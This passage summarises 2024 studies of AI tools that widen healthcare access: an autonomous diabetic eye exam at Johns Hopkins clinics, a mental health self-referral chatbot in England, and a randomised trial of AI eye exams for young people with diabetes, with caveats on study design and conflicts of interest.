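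*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity in underserved populations* (Jane Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared clinics at Johns Hopkins Medicine in Maryland that introduced the AI with clinics that didn't, using records on more than 17,000 patients. From 2019 to 2021, the share of Black patients who had their yearly eye test rose by 12.2 percentage points at the clinics with AI and fell by 0.6 points at the others. Across all patients, the change was 7.6 points better at the clinics with AI, so the tool seems to have both raised the average and narrowed a racial gap.

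A chatbot may also have helped more people seek mental health care in England. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Johanna Habicht and colleagues, 2024) compared services that let people refer themselves through the chatbot with similar services that didn't. Referrals rose 15% at services with the chatbot and 6% at those without it. Among people from ethnic minorities, they rose 29% at the services with the chatbot. These figures count referrals, which are only the first step toward treatment. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, the company that makes the chatbot.

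Neither study assigned the tool at random. The clinics and services that adopted it may have been making other efforts to reach these patients, and the pandemic disrupted care unevenly between 2019 and 2021. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but others could still have affected the results.

Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye exam during their clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. The AI found signs of eye disease in 25 patients, but only 16 of them went on to see an eye doctor.
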